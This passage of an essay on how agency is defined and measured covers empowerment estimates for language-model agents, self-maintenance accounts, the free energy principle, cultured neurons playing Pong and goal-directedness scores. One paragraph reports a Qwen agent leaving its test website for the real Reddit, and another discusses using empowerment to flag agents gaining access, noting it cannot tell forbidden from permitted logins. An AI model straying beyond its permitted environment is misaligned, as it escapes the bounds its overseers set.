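To check the estimates, the researchers used two games in which they could also calculate the true values. In one, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with four boxes. In the other, it solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the states were identical.

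The results are less clear when the observations are reworded. In the main comparison, the program's typical error on reworded text was 0.048 bits on the grid and 0.127 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.302 and 0.438 for counting. But in an appendix to the same paper, the average estimate for the reworded Tower of Hanoi is 0.025 bits, when the true value is 0.295. The evidence that the method tolerates varied language is therefore strong only for the grid.

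In the games, Song and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. These are old models, far weaker than those of late 2026. Estimated empowerment generally rose and fell with the rewards the agents earned. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The paper reports these decreases as 99% and 65%, which do not quite match the rounded figures. Letting agents see their responses from up to three earlier steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

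### Websites, customer service and a login

A more realistic test used WebArena, a set of copies of working websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's o3 and a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. On three of the four sites, which imitated GitLab, Reddit and a shop's administration pages, the correlation between empowerment and reward ranged from 0.83 to 0.94.

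These correlations are based on only four models on each site, so interpreting them calls for some caution. The figures for three of the models on the Reddit copy illustrate the problem.

| Model | Tasks solved | Reward | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 0.015 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o has the highest reward and the highest empowerment of the three models. o3 solved the most tasks but has the lowest empowerment, slightly below that of a model that solved fewer than a third as many. o3's reward is lower than GPT-4o's because it took more steps, and a success counts for less the more steps it takes.

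On the fourth site, the customer's side of a shop, empowerment and reward were not clearly related. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could move around the shop well enough but had trouble reasoning about prices, a problem that more influence over the site would not fix.

The Qwen model produced a different failure on the Reddit copy. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test site for outside pages, most often the real Reddit. Its actions led to many different pages, which raised its estimated empowerment, but they didn't help with the tasks, and it did poorly on them.

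Across all four models and all four sites, the correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39. With 16 data points, a correlation of that size would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages an agent visited, did worse, with correlations between −0.38 and 0.16. The results support using empowerment to compare agents on some individual sites, but give little reason to compare scores across sites.

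Song and colleagues also used τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On airline tasks, empowerment was 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as the models' rewards. On retail tasks, the order was reversed. The smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls and got many different error messages. Because each call affected what the agent saw next, the empowerment estimate was high, although the models passed only 3% to 7% of the tasks.

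The last experiment looked at single actions. The researchers switched off automatic login on the shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one earlier step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory, it failed on all 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini had the memory and still failed on all 182 runs. The paper describes the page with the passwords as hidden, but the agents' standard instructions, printed in an appendix, include its address.

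Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The difference between valid and invalid entries was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries. Song and colleagues propose using such estimates to detect when an agent gains access to something important, without listing every such event in advance.

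Detecting jumps in influence is probably the most promising use of the measure, since a jump is worth investigating whatever caused it. Someone would still have to investigate, because the estimate depends only on what the agent did and observed. A forbidden login would score the same as a permitted one if it opened the same pages.

### Which outcomes matter

Klyubin and colleagues imagined an animal that lives in complete darkness. If evolution favoured empowerment, the animal would lose its eyes, which take up resources and show it nothing. If it could produce a flash of light, however, it would keep both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful. Empowerment also doesn't reflect how much an outcome matters. A person with twenty switches, each connected to its own lamp, has 20 bits of empowerment, while a person with one switch that opens or closes a floodgate has 1 bit.

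Supporters can reply that options are useful for almost any purpose, so an agent that keeps them open will usually be ready for whatever turns out to matter. Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a stand-in for this readiness. They also point out that an agent with zero empowerment can no longer affect anything it perceives, which from its own point of view amounts to death. They acknowledge that no one has conclusively shown that evolution favours empowerment. Some goals also lie where options are few. An agent that followed empowerment alone would stay in the open even if it had a parcel to deliver to a corner of the grid. Song and colleagues make a similar point about salary negotiations, where one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

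The measure also fits badly with the view of agency as feedback. If a thermostat holds a room's temperature perfectly constant, as Ashby's ideal regulator would, its actions carry no information about its later readings, so its measured influence is zero even though it succeeds. Its empowerment, which measures the influence it could exert, may still be high because it could have held the room at some other temperature, but this would be equally true if it had let the room freeze.

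One remedy is to count only some of the effects. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), which extends the measure to groups, includes a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. With a suitable sensor, the measure would count the floodgate but not the lamps. But whoever chooses the sensor must already know which effects matter.

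Klyubin and colleagues contrasted empowerment with homeostasis, which keeps essential variables within limits. These variables differ from one kind of organism to another, and evolution has determined which of them each kind must control. Empowerment can be defined without specifying such variables, so it applies to anything with sensors and actions, but it gives no reason to care more about the floodgate than the lamps.

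## The view that agency begins with self-maintenance

Some outcomes matter more than others to a bacterium because some of them kill it. Empowerment leaves out this difference, but a fourth account of agency starts from it. On this account, a goal is a system's own only if the system's continued existence depends on it. A torpedo seeks ships because its designers wanted to sink them, whereas a bacterium must find food to survive.

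### From homeostasis to norms

The idea goes back to Cannon's homeostasis and to Ashby's essential variables, which must stay within certain limits for an organism to survive. But Ashby chose the limits for his homeostat himself, and exceeding them did the machine no harm. If it never found a stable setting, it would keep searching.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing keeps its own organisation constant. They used the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for a network of processes that makes its own parts, unlike a car factory, which makes cars. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

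A system can produce itself without being an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss a cell whose sugar concentration evens out by passive osmosis. The cell makes its own membrane and may benefit from the exchange, but it does nothing to cause the exchange. A cell that pumps ions through its membrane against their natural flow does act, though only in a very simple way.

They base their argument for norms on the fact that an organism's processes run down if they are separated from one another. The organism therefore lasts only as long as it keeps doing certain things, and it can fail to do them. A bacterium can fail to reach sugar, and this is a failure whether or not an observer judges it to be one, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. They define an agent as a network of interdependent processes that adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help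 keep some of those processes going. A candle flame meets half of this definition, because it melts the wax that feeds it but doesn't adjust when the wax runs low.

The norm in this argument is thin, meaning that it is only a standard by which a process can go wrong and does not imply that anyone should care. This is a reply to the objection that "it will die without sugar" does not imply "it ought to find sugar". The argument would be a poor one if it offered only that inference.

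People whose goals threaten their own survival, such as hunger strikers, are a harder case. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for them by letting the self-sustaining network consist of habits, patterns of brain activity or social practices as well as chemical reactions. Life is then sufficient for agency but not necessary, and a hunger striker maintains a way of life. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces the same kind of organisation from protocells to human autonomy. The wider definition raises a problem, however, because a smoking habit also sustains itself and adjusts to circumstances, so it may have norms of its own that are not the smoker's.

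### Counting the bits that matter for survival

Shannon's measure treats all correlations alike. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to pick out the ones that mean something to a system, namely those it needs in order to go on existing. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a system, an environment, a time span and a "viability function", which measures how far the system still exists at the end of that time.
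2. Measure how much information the system has about its environment.
3. Scramble some of this information, change nothing else, and see how viable the system is at the end.
4. Find the scrambling that removes the most information without changing viability. The bits that remain are the meaningful ones.

Rocks swapped between fields would crumble no faster, and hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean would last about as long as before. But birds that have hidden food for the winter would probably starve in an unfamiliar forest, because their memories would no longer match the hiding places.

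Kolchinsky and Wolpert worked through a small model in which food lies at one of five places in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts at place 3, has exact information about where the food is and moves towards it. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating. Its information about the food's location amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

Suppose instead that the agent's target is random. In three cases out of five, the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, and the agent can eat without moving. In the other two, the food is at an end of the row, and the agent gets close enough only if its target is one of the two places on that side. It therefore eats in 76% of cases (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) instead of all of them, so some of the information must matter.

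The agent loses nothing, however, if it can't tell places 2, 3 and 4 apart. It only has to distinguish "left end", "right end" and "somewhere in the middle", which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Their entropy is 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are correct but meaningless to this agent. If the agent also had a thousand bits about the colour of the sky, the amount of meaningful information would still be 1.37 bits.

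The method also covers harmful information. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if its sensor were broken. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count this as a kind of misrepresentation, a concept that Shannon's theory lacks. They suggest that the more meaningful information a system has, the more it is an agent.

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a more lifelike forager. The forager moves across a plane at constant speed, burns fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. It can sense food within a distance R and collect it within a shorter distance r. The researchers added random errors to the direction in which it sensed food and measured its average lifetime over 10,000 runs at each of 200 levels of error.

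The errors made almost no difference up to a threshold, beyond which lifetimes fell steeply. The threshold depends only on the ratio of r to R, not on the forager's speed or rate of fuel use. If the forager senses twice as far as it can reach, it can be wrong by 30 degrees either way and still touch the food as it passes. It therefore needs to narrow the direction down to 60 degrees, or one-sixth of the circle, which takes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. If it senses ten times as far as it can reach, it needs nearly 5 bits.

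This result departs from the 2018 definition, which, read strictly, counts every bit whose loss changes viability at all. A forager with a slightly inaccurate sensor takes slightly longer routes, which shortens its lifetime a little even above the threshold, so every bit is meaningful under that definition. Sowinski and colleagues in effect count only the bits whose loss changes viability a lot. The value of information also depends on the surroundings. If food is plentiful enough relative to the forager's speed, the forager lives almost forever with no working sensor because it keeps running into food by accident.

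Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise earlier theories for measuring meaning by goals that a scientist assigns from outside. But they acknowledge that the scientist also has to choose the viability function. They choose low entropy because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. As they note, a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would count as having survived. They reply that a viability function applies to any physical system, and that something that no longer exists can achieve hardly any goal. This makes their choice less arbitrary than most.

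### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to derive perception and action from the need to stay in existence. His free energy principle begins with a boundary called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside. Given the state of the blanket, the inside carries no further information about the outside. A bacterium's blanket would include the receptors through which its surroundings affect it and the flagella through which it affects its surroundings.

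A fish that survives spends nearly all its time in water, so most of what it senses is typical for a fish. The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), where p(o) is the observation's probability for that kind of creature. Entropy is average surprise, so a creature that keeps its surprise low also keeps its entropy low, which is what Kolchinsky and Wolpert mean by viability.

An organism usually can't calculate surprise, because this would require adding up every possible cause of what it senses. Friston's proposal is that it lowers a substitute, the variational free energy:

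F = Σ q(s) log₂ [q(s) / p(s,o)] = D(q ‖ p(s|o)) − log₂ p(o).

Here s is the state of the world outside the organism, q(s) is the probability distribution over s that the organism's internal states encode, and p(s,o) is its model of the joint probability of states and observations. D measures how far q is from the correct probabilities given the observation. Since D is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise.

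Suppose a lizard's model gives an 80% chance that the lizard is in the sun. In the model, the lizard's skin is warm 90% of the time in the sun and 10% of the time in the shade. Its skin is now cool.

| | Probability it gives to sun | Skin | Free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | Cool | 2.69 |
| After perception | 31% | Cool | 1.94 |
| After action | 97% | Warm | 0.43 |

Perception lowers free energy by correcting the lizard's probabilities, until only the surprise of having cool skin is left. To lower free energy further, the lizard has to move into the sun.

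The theory is attractive because one quantity covers so much. It also offers an answer to a question Powers left open, which is where an organism's highest reference values come from. If a mammal's model expects a body temperature that follows a bell curve around 37 degrees, surprise grows with the square of the distance from 37. Lowering surprise is then the same as regulating temperature, and the reference value is the temperature animals of that kind must have to persist.

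Critics have asked why a creature that minimises surprise wouldn't sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens. The usual reply is that an animal that expects to eat would soon find its hunger very surprising. That is fair, but it explains the animal's behaviour by its expectations rather than by free energy, and almost any behaviour lowers surprise given suitable expectations.

Other objections concern the mathematics. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) showed that different papers used non-equivalent definitions of Markov blankets, and gave counterexamples to Friston's original statement of a central result. Friston and two co-workers replied that the critique dealt with an early formulation, and they used the critique to clarify the conditions under which the argument holds.

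Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined linear systems with random noise, the simplest to which the principle might apply. They found that the required conditions hold for only a narrow range of these systems, and that those that qualify lack the asymmetry between sensing and acting that living things normally have. A key step in the derivation also treats the movement of a system's average state as equal to the average of its movements, which is not true in general. In reply, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agreed that the earlier equations were ambiguous about how a system's most likely state moves, but objected that the critique misinterprets how surprise and free energy are related, especially where each reaches its minimum.

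The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and his co-workers raised a different problem. Markov blankets are features of statistical models, and a model's having one doesn't show that there is a real boundary in the world. In a heating system, for instance, the temperature of the water in the pipe may be all that links the boiler to the radiator. The pipe is then a Markov blanket between them, but nobody would conclude that the radiator is an agent that perceives the boiler.

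Some defenders have since made more modest claims. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) presents the theory as a set of tools for modelling systems that look as if they were estimating the causes of what they sense. This protects the mathematics from Bruineberg's objection but weakens the link with agency. A stone persists and rarely enters states that are unusual for a stone, so it too can look as if it were keeping its surprise low. Unlike the scrambling test, the free energy principle alone does not distinguish the stone from the bird.

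### Machines with needs

A programmer can give a machine something like hunger. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, and the programmer normally decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead tied reward to the state of a body. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes the body's state in their theory as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity. Drive is the distance from that point to the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

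Suppose an animal is 6 units short of sugar and 8 units too cold. By Pythagoras' theorem, its drive is 10. A meal that makes up all the missing sugar reduces the drive to 8, which gives a reward of 2. A place by the fire that removes all the cold reduces the drive to 6, which gives a reward of 4, so the animal should warm up first. If the animal had just eaten, the same meal would give a negative reward because it would push the sugar level past the set point.

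Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this kind of reward amounts to keeping the body stable. The core of the reasoning fits on one line. If Dₜ is the drive at step t and γ is the factor, below 1, by which the agent discounts each further step, then the total reward is

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁.

The present drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent collects the most reward by keeping its future drives as small as possible. This depends on discounting. With γ = 1, only the first and last drives would count, and a route through near-starvation would yield as much reward as a safe one if both ended at the same drive.

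Later work, such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, combines this kind of reward with deep neural networks. Programs that use active inference, the branch of Friston's theory that deals with action, instead choose the actions with the lowest expected free energy. This favours actions that lead to preferred outcomes and actions that reduce uncertainty. In both approaches, however, a designer specifies the set point or the preferred outcomes, and the program would run just as well with a set point that would kill a real animal.

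### Neurons that played Pong

Living cells avoid some of these doubts, since nobody has to program them to stay alive. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes sheets of roughly a million brain cells, grown from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips that can both stimulate and record them. The chips connected the cells to a simple version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated one area of the sheet in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in two other areas moved the paddle up or down.

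The method for training the neurons came from the free energy principle. If neurons act to avoid surprise, unpredictable stimulation should work as a punishment. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst of 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of random stimulation and the ball restarted in a random direction.

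The main experiment comprised 399 sessions, and compared the first five minutes of play with the rest, up to the twentieth minute.

| Group | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cells (9 cultures) | 101 | Yes |
| Human cells (11 cultures) | 138 | Yes |
| Chips with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Cultures without information about the ball | 42 | No |
| Simulated play driven by random noise | 38 | No |

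By the later period, both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than every control group. The human cultures started out worse than the cell-free chips, so part of their improvement was catching up. The advantage was less consistent on other measures. For example, the human cultures had significantly more rallies of over three hits than the simulated players, but not significantly more than the cell-free chips. The 239 sessions with playing cultures came from only 20 cultures, so they are not independent tests.

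A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual stimulation, some received silence in its place, and others received no feedback, so the ball bounced on after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual stimulation improved significantly over time, but those that received silence did better in the later period than those with no feedback.

This is good evidence that feedback mattered, but weaker evidence that the cells were avoiding surprise. The signals for hits and misses differed in speed and length as well as in predictability. Kagan and colleagues mention that rapid firing can strengthen connections between neurons, so the bursts after a hit may have reinforced whatever the cells had just been doing. In the recordings, the cells' activity became more disordered after random stimulation, as the theory predicted, but even more disordered after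 silence, which produced less learning. Kagan and colleagues call the results supportive but not conclusive. They also found no robust learning from one day to the next.

The public argument was mostly about words. Kagan and colleagues had written that the cells displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Thirty researchers objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), liked the work but described the cells' behavior as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary, technical sense. The original paper had defined it as being "responsive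 to sensory impressions". A thermostat loosely meets that definition, so the critics were right that the word would mislead most readers. The work has continued, and in June 2026 Marks (2026) reported in *Australian Researchers Teach Disembodied Human Brain Cells to Play Doom* that human brain cells had learned to play Doom, a much more complicated game.

The important fact for the self-maintenance account is that the cells' survival did not depend on Pong, because they got their nutrients whether or not they hit the ball. The 2022 paper itself describes the goal of the behaviour as "externally defined". A supporter of the free energy principle could reply that the cells' goal was predictable input and that Pong was only a means to it. That goal would be the cells' own, provided the evidence that they avoid surprise holds up.

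### Whether a simulated need is a need

The forager of Sowinski and colleagues dies when its fuel reaches zero. On one view, it needs food, because what matters is how a system's processes depend on one another, not what they are made of. The forager's movement uses fuel, the fuel comes from food, and finding food takes movement, so if any of these fails, the others stop. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that agency doesn't require metabolism, and the scrambling test gives the forager a definite number of meaningful bits.

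The opposite answer is based on where the danger comes from. A cell's parts decay unless the cell keeps rebuilding them. In the simulation, the fuel level is a number in a computer's memory, and it falls only because a line of the program subtracts from it. If someone deleted that line, the forager would "live" forever without eating. The computer is the only thing there that could physically break down, and nothing the forager does helps keep it running.

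Someone who favours the first answer can say that a cell, too, decays only because of laws it didn't make, and that the program's rules play the role of physical laws for the forager. This seems right about the forager's behaviour, since a simulated need explains its movements as well as a real one would. It is less convincing about whose goal the forager is pursuing. The programmer can restart a dead forager from a saved copy, so by the standard of self-maintenance it had very little at stake.

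A robot that has to find its own charger is an intermediate case. It stops if its battery runs down before it gets there, but its casing and circuits remain intact, and anyone can restart it by plugging it in. Its information about the charger contributes a great deal to its viability if viability means still being able to move, but hardly at all if viability means low entropy, because a robot with a flat battery is then about as viable as one that is running. A robot that also had to repair and replace its own parts would have a need under either definition.

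## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

Whether a robot with a flat battery still exists depends on what an observer chooses to count as existing. Supporters of the self-maintenance account try to minimize such choices. These choices are unavoidable on the fifth account of agency, because whether something is an agent then depends partly on how someone describes it.

### The intentional stance

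The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's material and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on what the thing is for, such as expecting an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance means treating the thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, that is enough for the system to have beliefs and goals.

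Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. For a neural network that plays Go, a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. A thermostat falls between the two, because its rule and its goal are about equally easy to state.

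Dennett held that the patterns are real, so agency isn't only in the eye of the beholder. He imagined Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. When a stockbroker phones in an order for shares, they correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, or even another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't notice this would have missed something true about the world.

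In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that any pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has spotted it. Suppose someone records 1,000 times whether a heater is on, which takes 1,000 bits. If the heater is on whenever the room is below 20 degrees, with ten exceptions, then anyone who has the temperature record needs only the rule and a list of exceptions, and the list takes about 78 bits. Two people may prefer different rules, one shorter but with more exceptions, and Dennett thought both patterns could be real.

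The criterion makes patterns objective, but it doesn't show that this pattern involves a goal, because "on below 20 degrees" is a mechanical rule. Dennett's view requires comparing two kinds of description.

### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A device hypothesis specifies directly how a system responds to its inputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal, and predicts that the system will take the best action for that goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

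P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent wants one of the balloons, each with equal probability, and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The device's moves depend on what is in front of it and on its last move, and the observer does not know in advance which move goes with which situation.

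Suppose a system has taken ten steps along an empty corridor towards the red balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. If its goal is the red balloon, all ten steps were correct. The chance of this, averaged over all mistake rates from 0 to 1, is 1/11. Red is one of four possible goals, and the other three add almost nothing, so the agent hypothesis gives the walk a probability of about 1/44. A device would have faced the same situation ten times and gone forward each time. The chance of this, averaged over every way of dividing the probability among the four moves, is 1/286. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 for an agent, a probability of 87%.

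If all four balloons are behind the system, every step is a mistake under the agent hypothesis, and the walk has a probability of about 1 in 650,000. Its probability under the device hypothesis is still 1 in 286, so the system is almost certainly a device, even though it did exactly the same thing in both cases. If the observer added "reach the far end of the corridor" to the list of goals, the verdict would change back to "agent".

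In one trial, a system went straight to a balloon, and the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away also counted as an agent, because it was unlikely to have got there by accident. Systems that ran in circles or followed walls counted as devices. Another system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a second. It looked more like a device than an agent with a single goal, but once the observer allowed for changes of goal, it was overwhelmingly likely to be an agent.

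If the hypotheses include every possible program, the observer's starting assumptions generally matter less and less as the evidence grows, because programs in one general-purpose language can be translated into another by adding a fixed amount of code. But the same reasoning undermines the comparison between agent and device descriptions. A device description can contain a complete planning program, which also adds only a fixed amount of code, so it can never do worse than the agent description by more than a constant. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions for computing time as well as length, which greatly weakens this effect.

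### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this method in *Discovering Agents*. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too short to compress. Second, an observer who looks only at what a system does can mistake an accident for a purpose. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as any agent could.

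They propose instead that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it may slip the other way. Cheese appears on one of the outer squares. The causal diagram is

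move → position → cheese.

An experimenter can alter the ice to change how the mouse's position depends on its move, and can alter where the cheese usually appears to change how getting the cheese depends on the mouse's position. Kenton and colleagues start with a 25% chance of slipping and a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

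| Chance of slipping | Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 70% | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | Left |
| 75% | 90% | 30% | Left |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | Right |

If the mouse is after the cheese and has enough trials to learn each arrangement, it will change its move whenever either number changes.

Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the experimenter instead stops the mouse's move from affecting its position, the mouse no longer responds to where the cheese is, so its earlier responses must have depended on what its moves could achieve. The procedure then labels the move a decision and the cheese the goal.

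Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. For example, agents must always choose optimally, and the experimenter must be able to set each causal relationship freely and let the agents learn how it has been set. The procedure makes mistakes when these assumptions fail. If a person and a robot share a goal, it merges them into a single agent.

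This definition excludes accidents better than prediction alone, but whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much of its history the observer includes. Suppose a game-playing program has been trained and can no longer learn. If someone reverses its controls, it will keep playing as before and lose. By this definition, the program alone is not an agent, but the program together with its training process is, because training with the reversed controls would have produced a different program.

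The result also depends on which variables the diagram includes. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program in which one part acts and another predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed diagram of the program contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single agent, and they consider both diagrams accurate.

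### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a score. The observer chooses a candidate goal and works out how a system would behave at every possible success rate, from the worst possible, through random, to perfect. The observer assumes that the system behaves as randomly as each success rate allows, then picks the rate that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is how much better this prediction is than random guessing.

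Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average surprise under this prediction is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so the score is 0.28 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 1 bit. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well.

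A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. The score also falls as a goal becomes easier. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in one experiment on a small grid, a perfect player's score fell because more ways of moving would have reached the target by luck.

The score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the candidate goals include the system's own outputs, any system without randomness gets the highest possible score, for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. Measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would therefore reveal very little. If the observer overlooks the outcome a system is pursuing, the score may be much too low, so MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness. A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

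### Goals in language models

A clumsy system gets a low score even if it does its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort by calculating

(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

The achievable result is what a model would get if it fully used the abilities it shows on separate subtasks. In one task, a model had to measure blocks with an unreliable instrument and then build the tallest possible tower from two of them. If two random blocks give 15 centimetres on average, and the model measures accurately enough to reach 17 but reaches only 16.5, it scores 0.75.

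Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a full score, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method requires the experimenter to name the goal in advance.

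Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model could be described as pursuing one goal with some lapses or as pursuing two goals, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which description is right.

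They then trained probes, small programs used to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be sensible on this map. Probing is an advance on counting mistakes, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose its moves.

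### Beliefs and goals that fit a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer already knows how a machine works inside. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker gets only indirect evidence about the state of the world. The observer can interpret the machine as solving a POMDP as long as the beliefs the observer assigns to its internal states change exactly as Bayes' rule requires and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues on embodied agents also requires attributed beliefs to stay consistent, but it does not use probabilities.

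In their example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the world is in the first of two states. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is certain that the world is in the second state. According to the model attributed to it, its next action will leave the world in either state with equal probability. It then receives a signal that is 20% likely in the first state and 60% likely in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first state should now be

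0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

and the machine's internal rule does change the number from 0 to 0.25.

The beliefs an observer attributes to a machine only have to be consistent. The two states need not exist outside the interpretation, and the machine never receives the rewards that define its supposed goal. An observer can therefore interpret a machine as an agent even if the beliefs attributed to it about its surroundings are completely false. This seems right, since people can also reason well from false beliefs, but it leaves open how many machines would qualify as agents.

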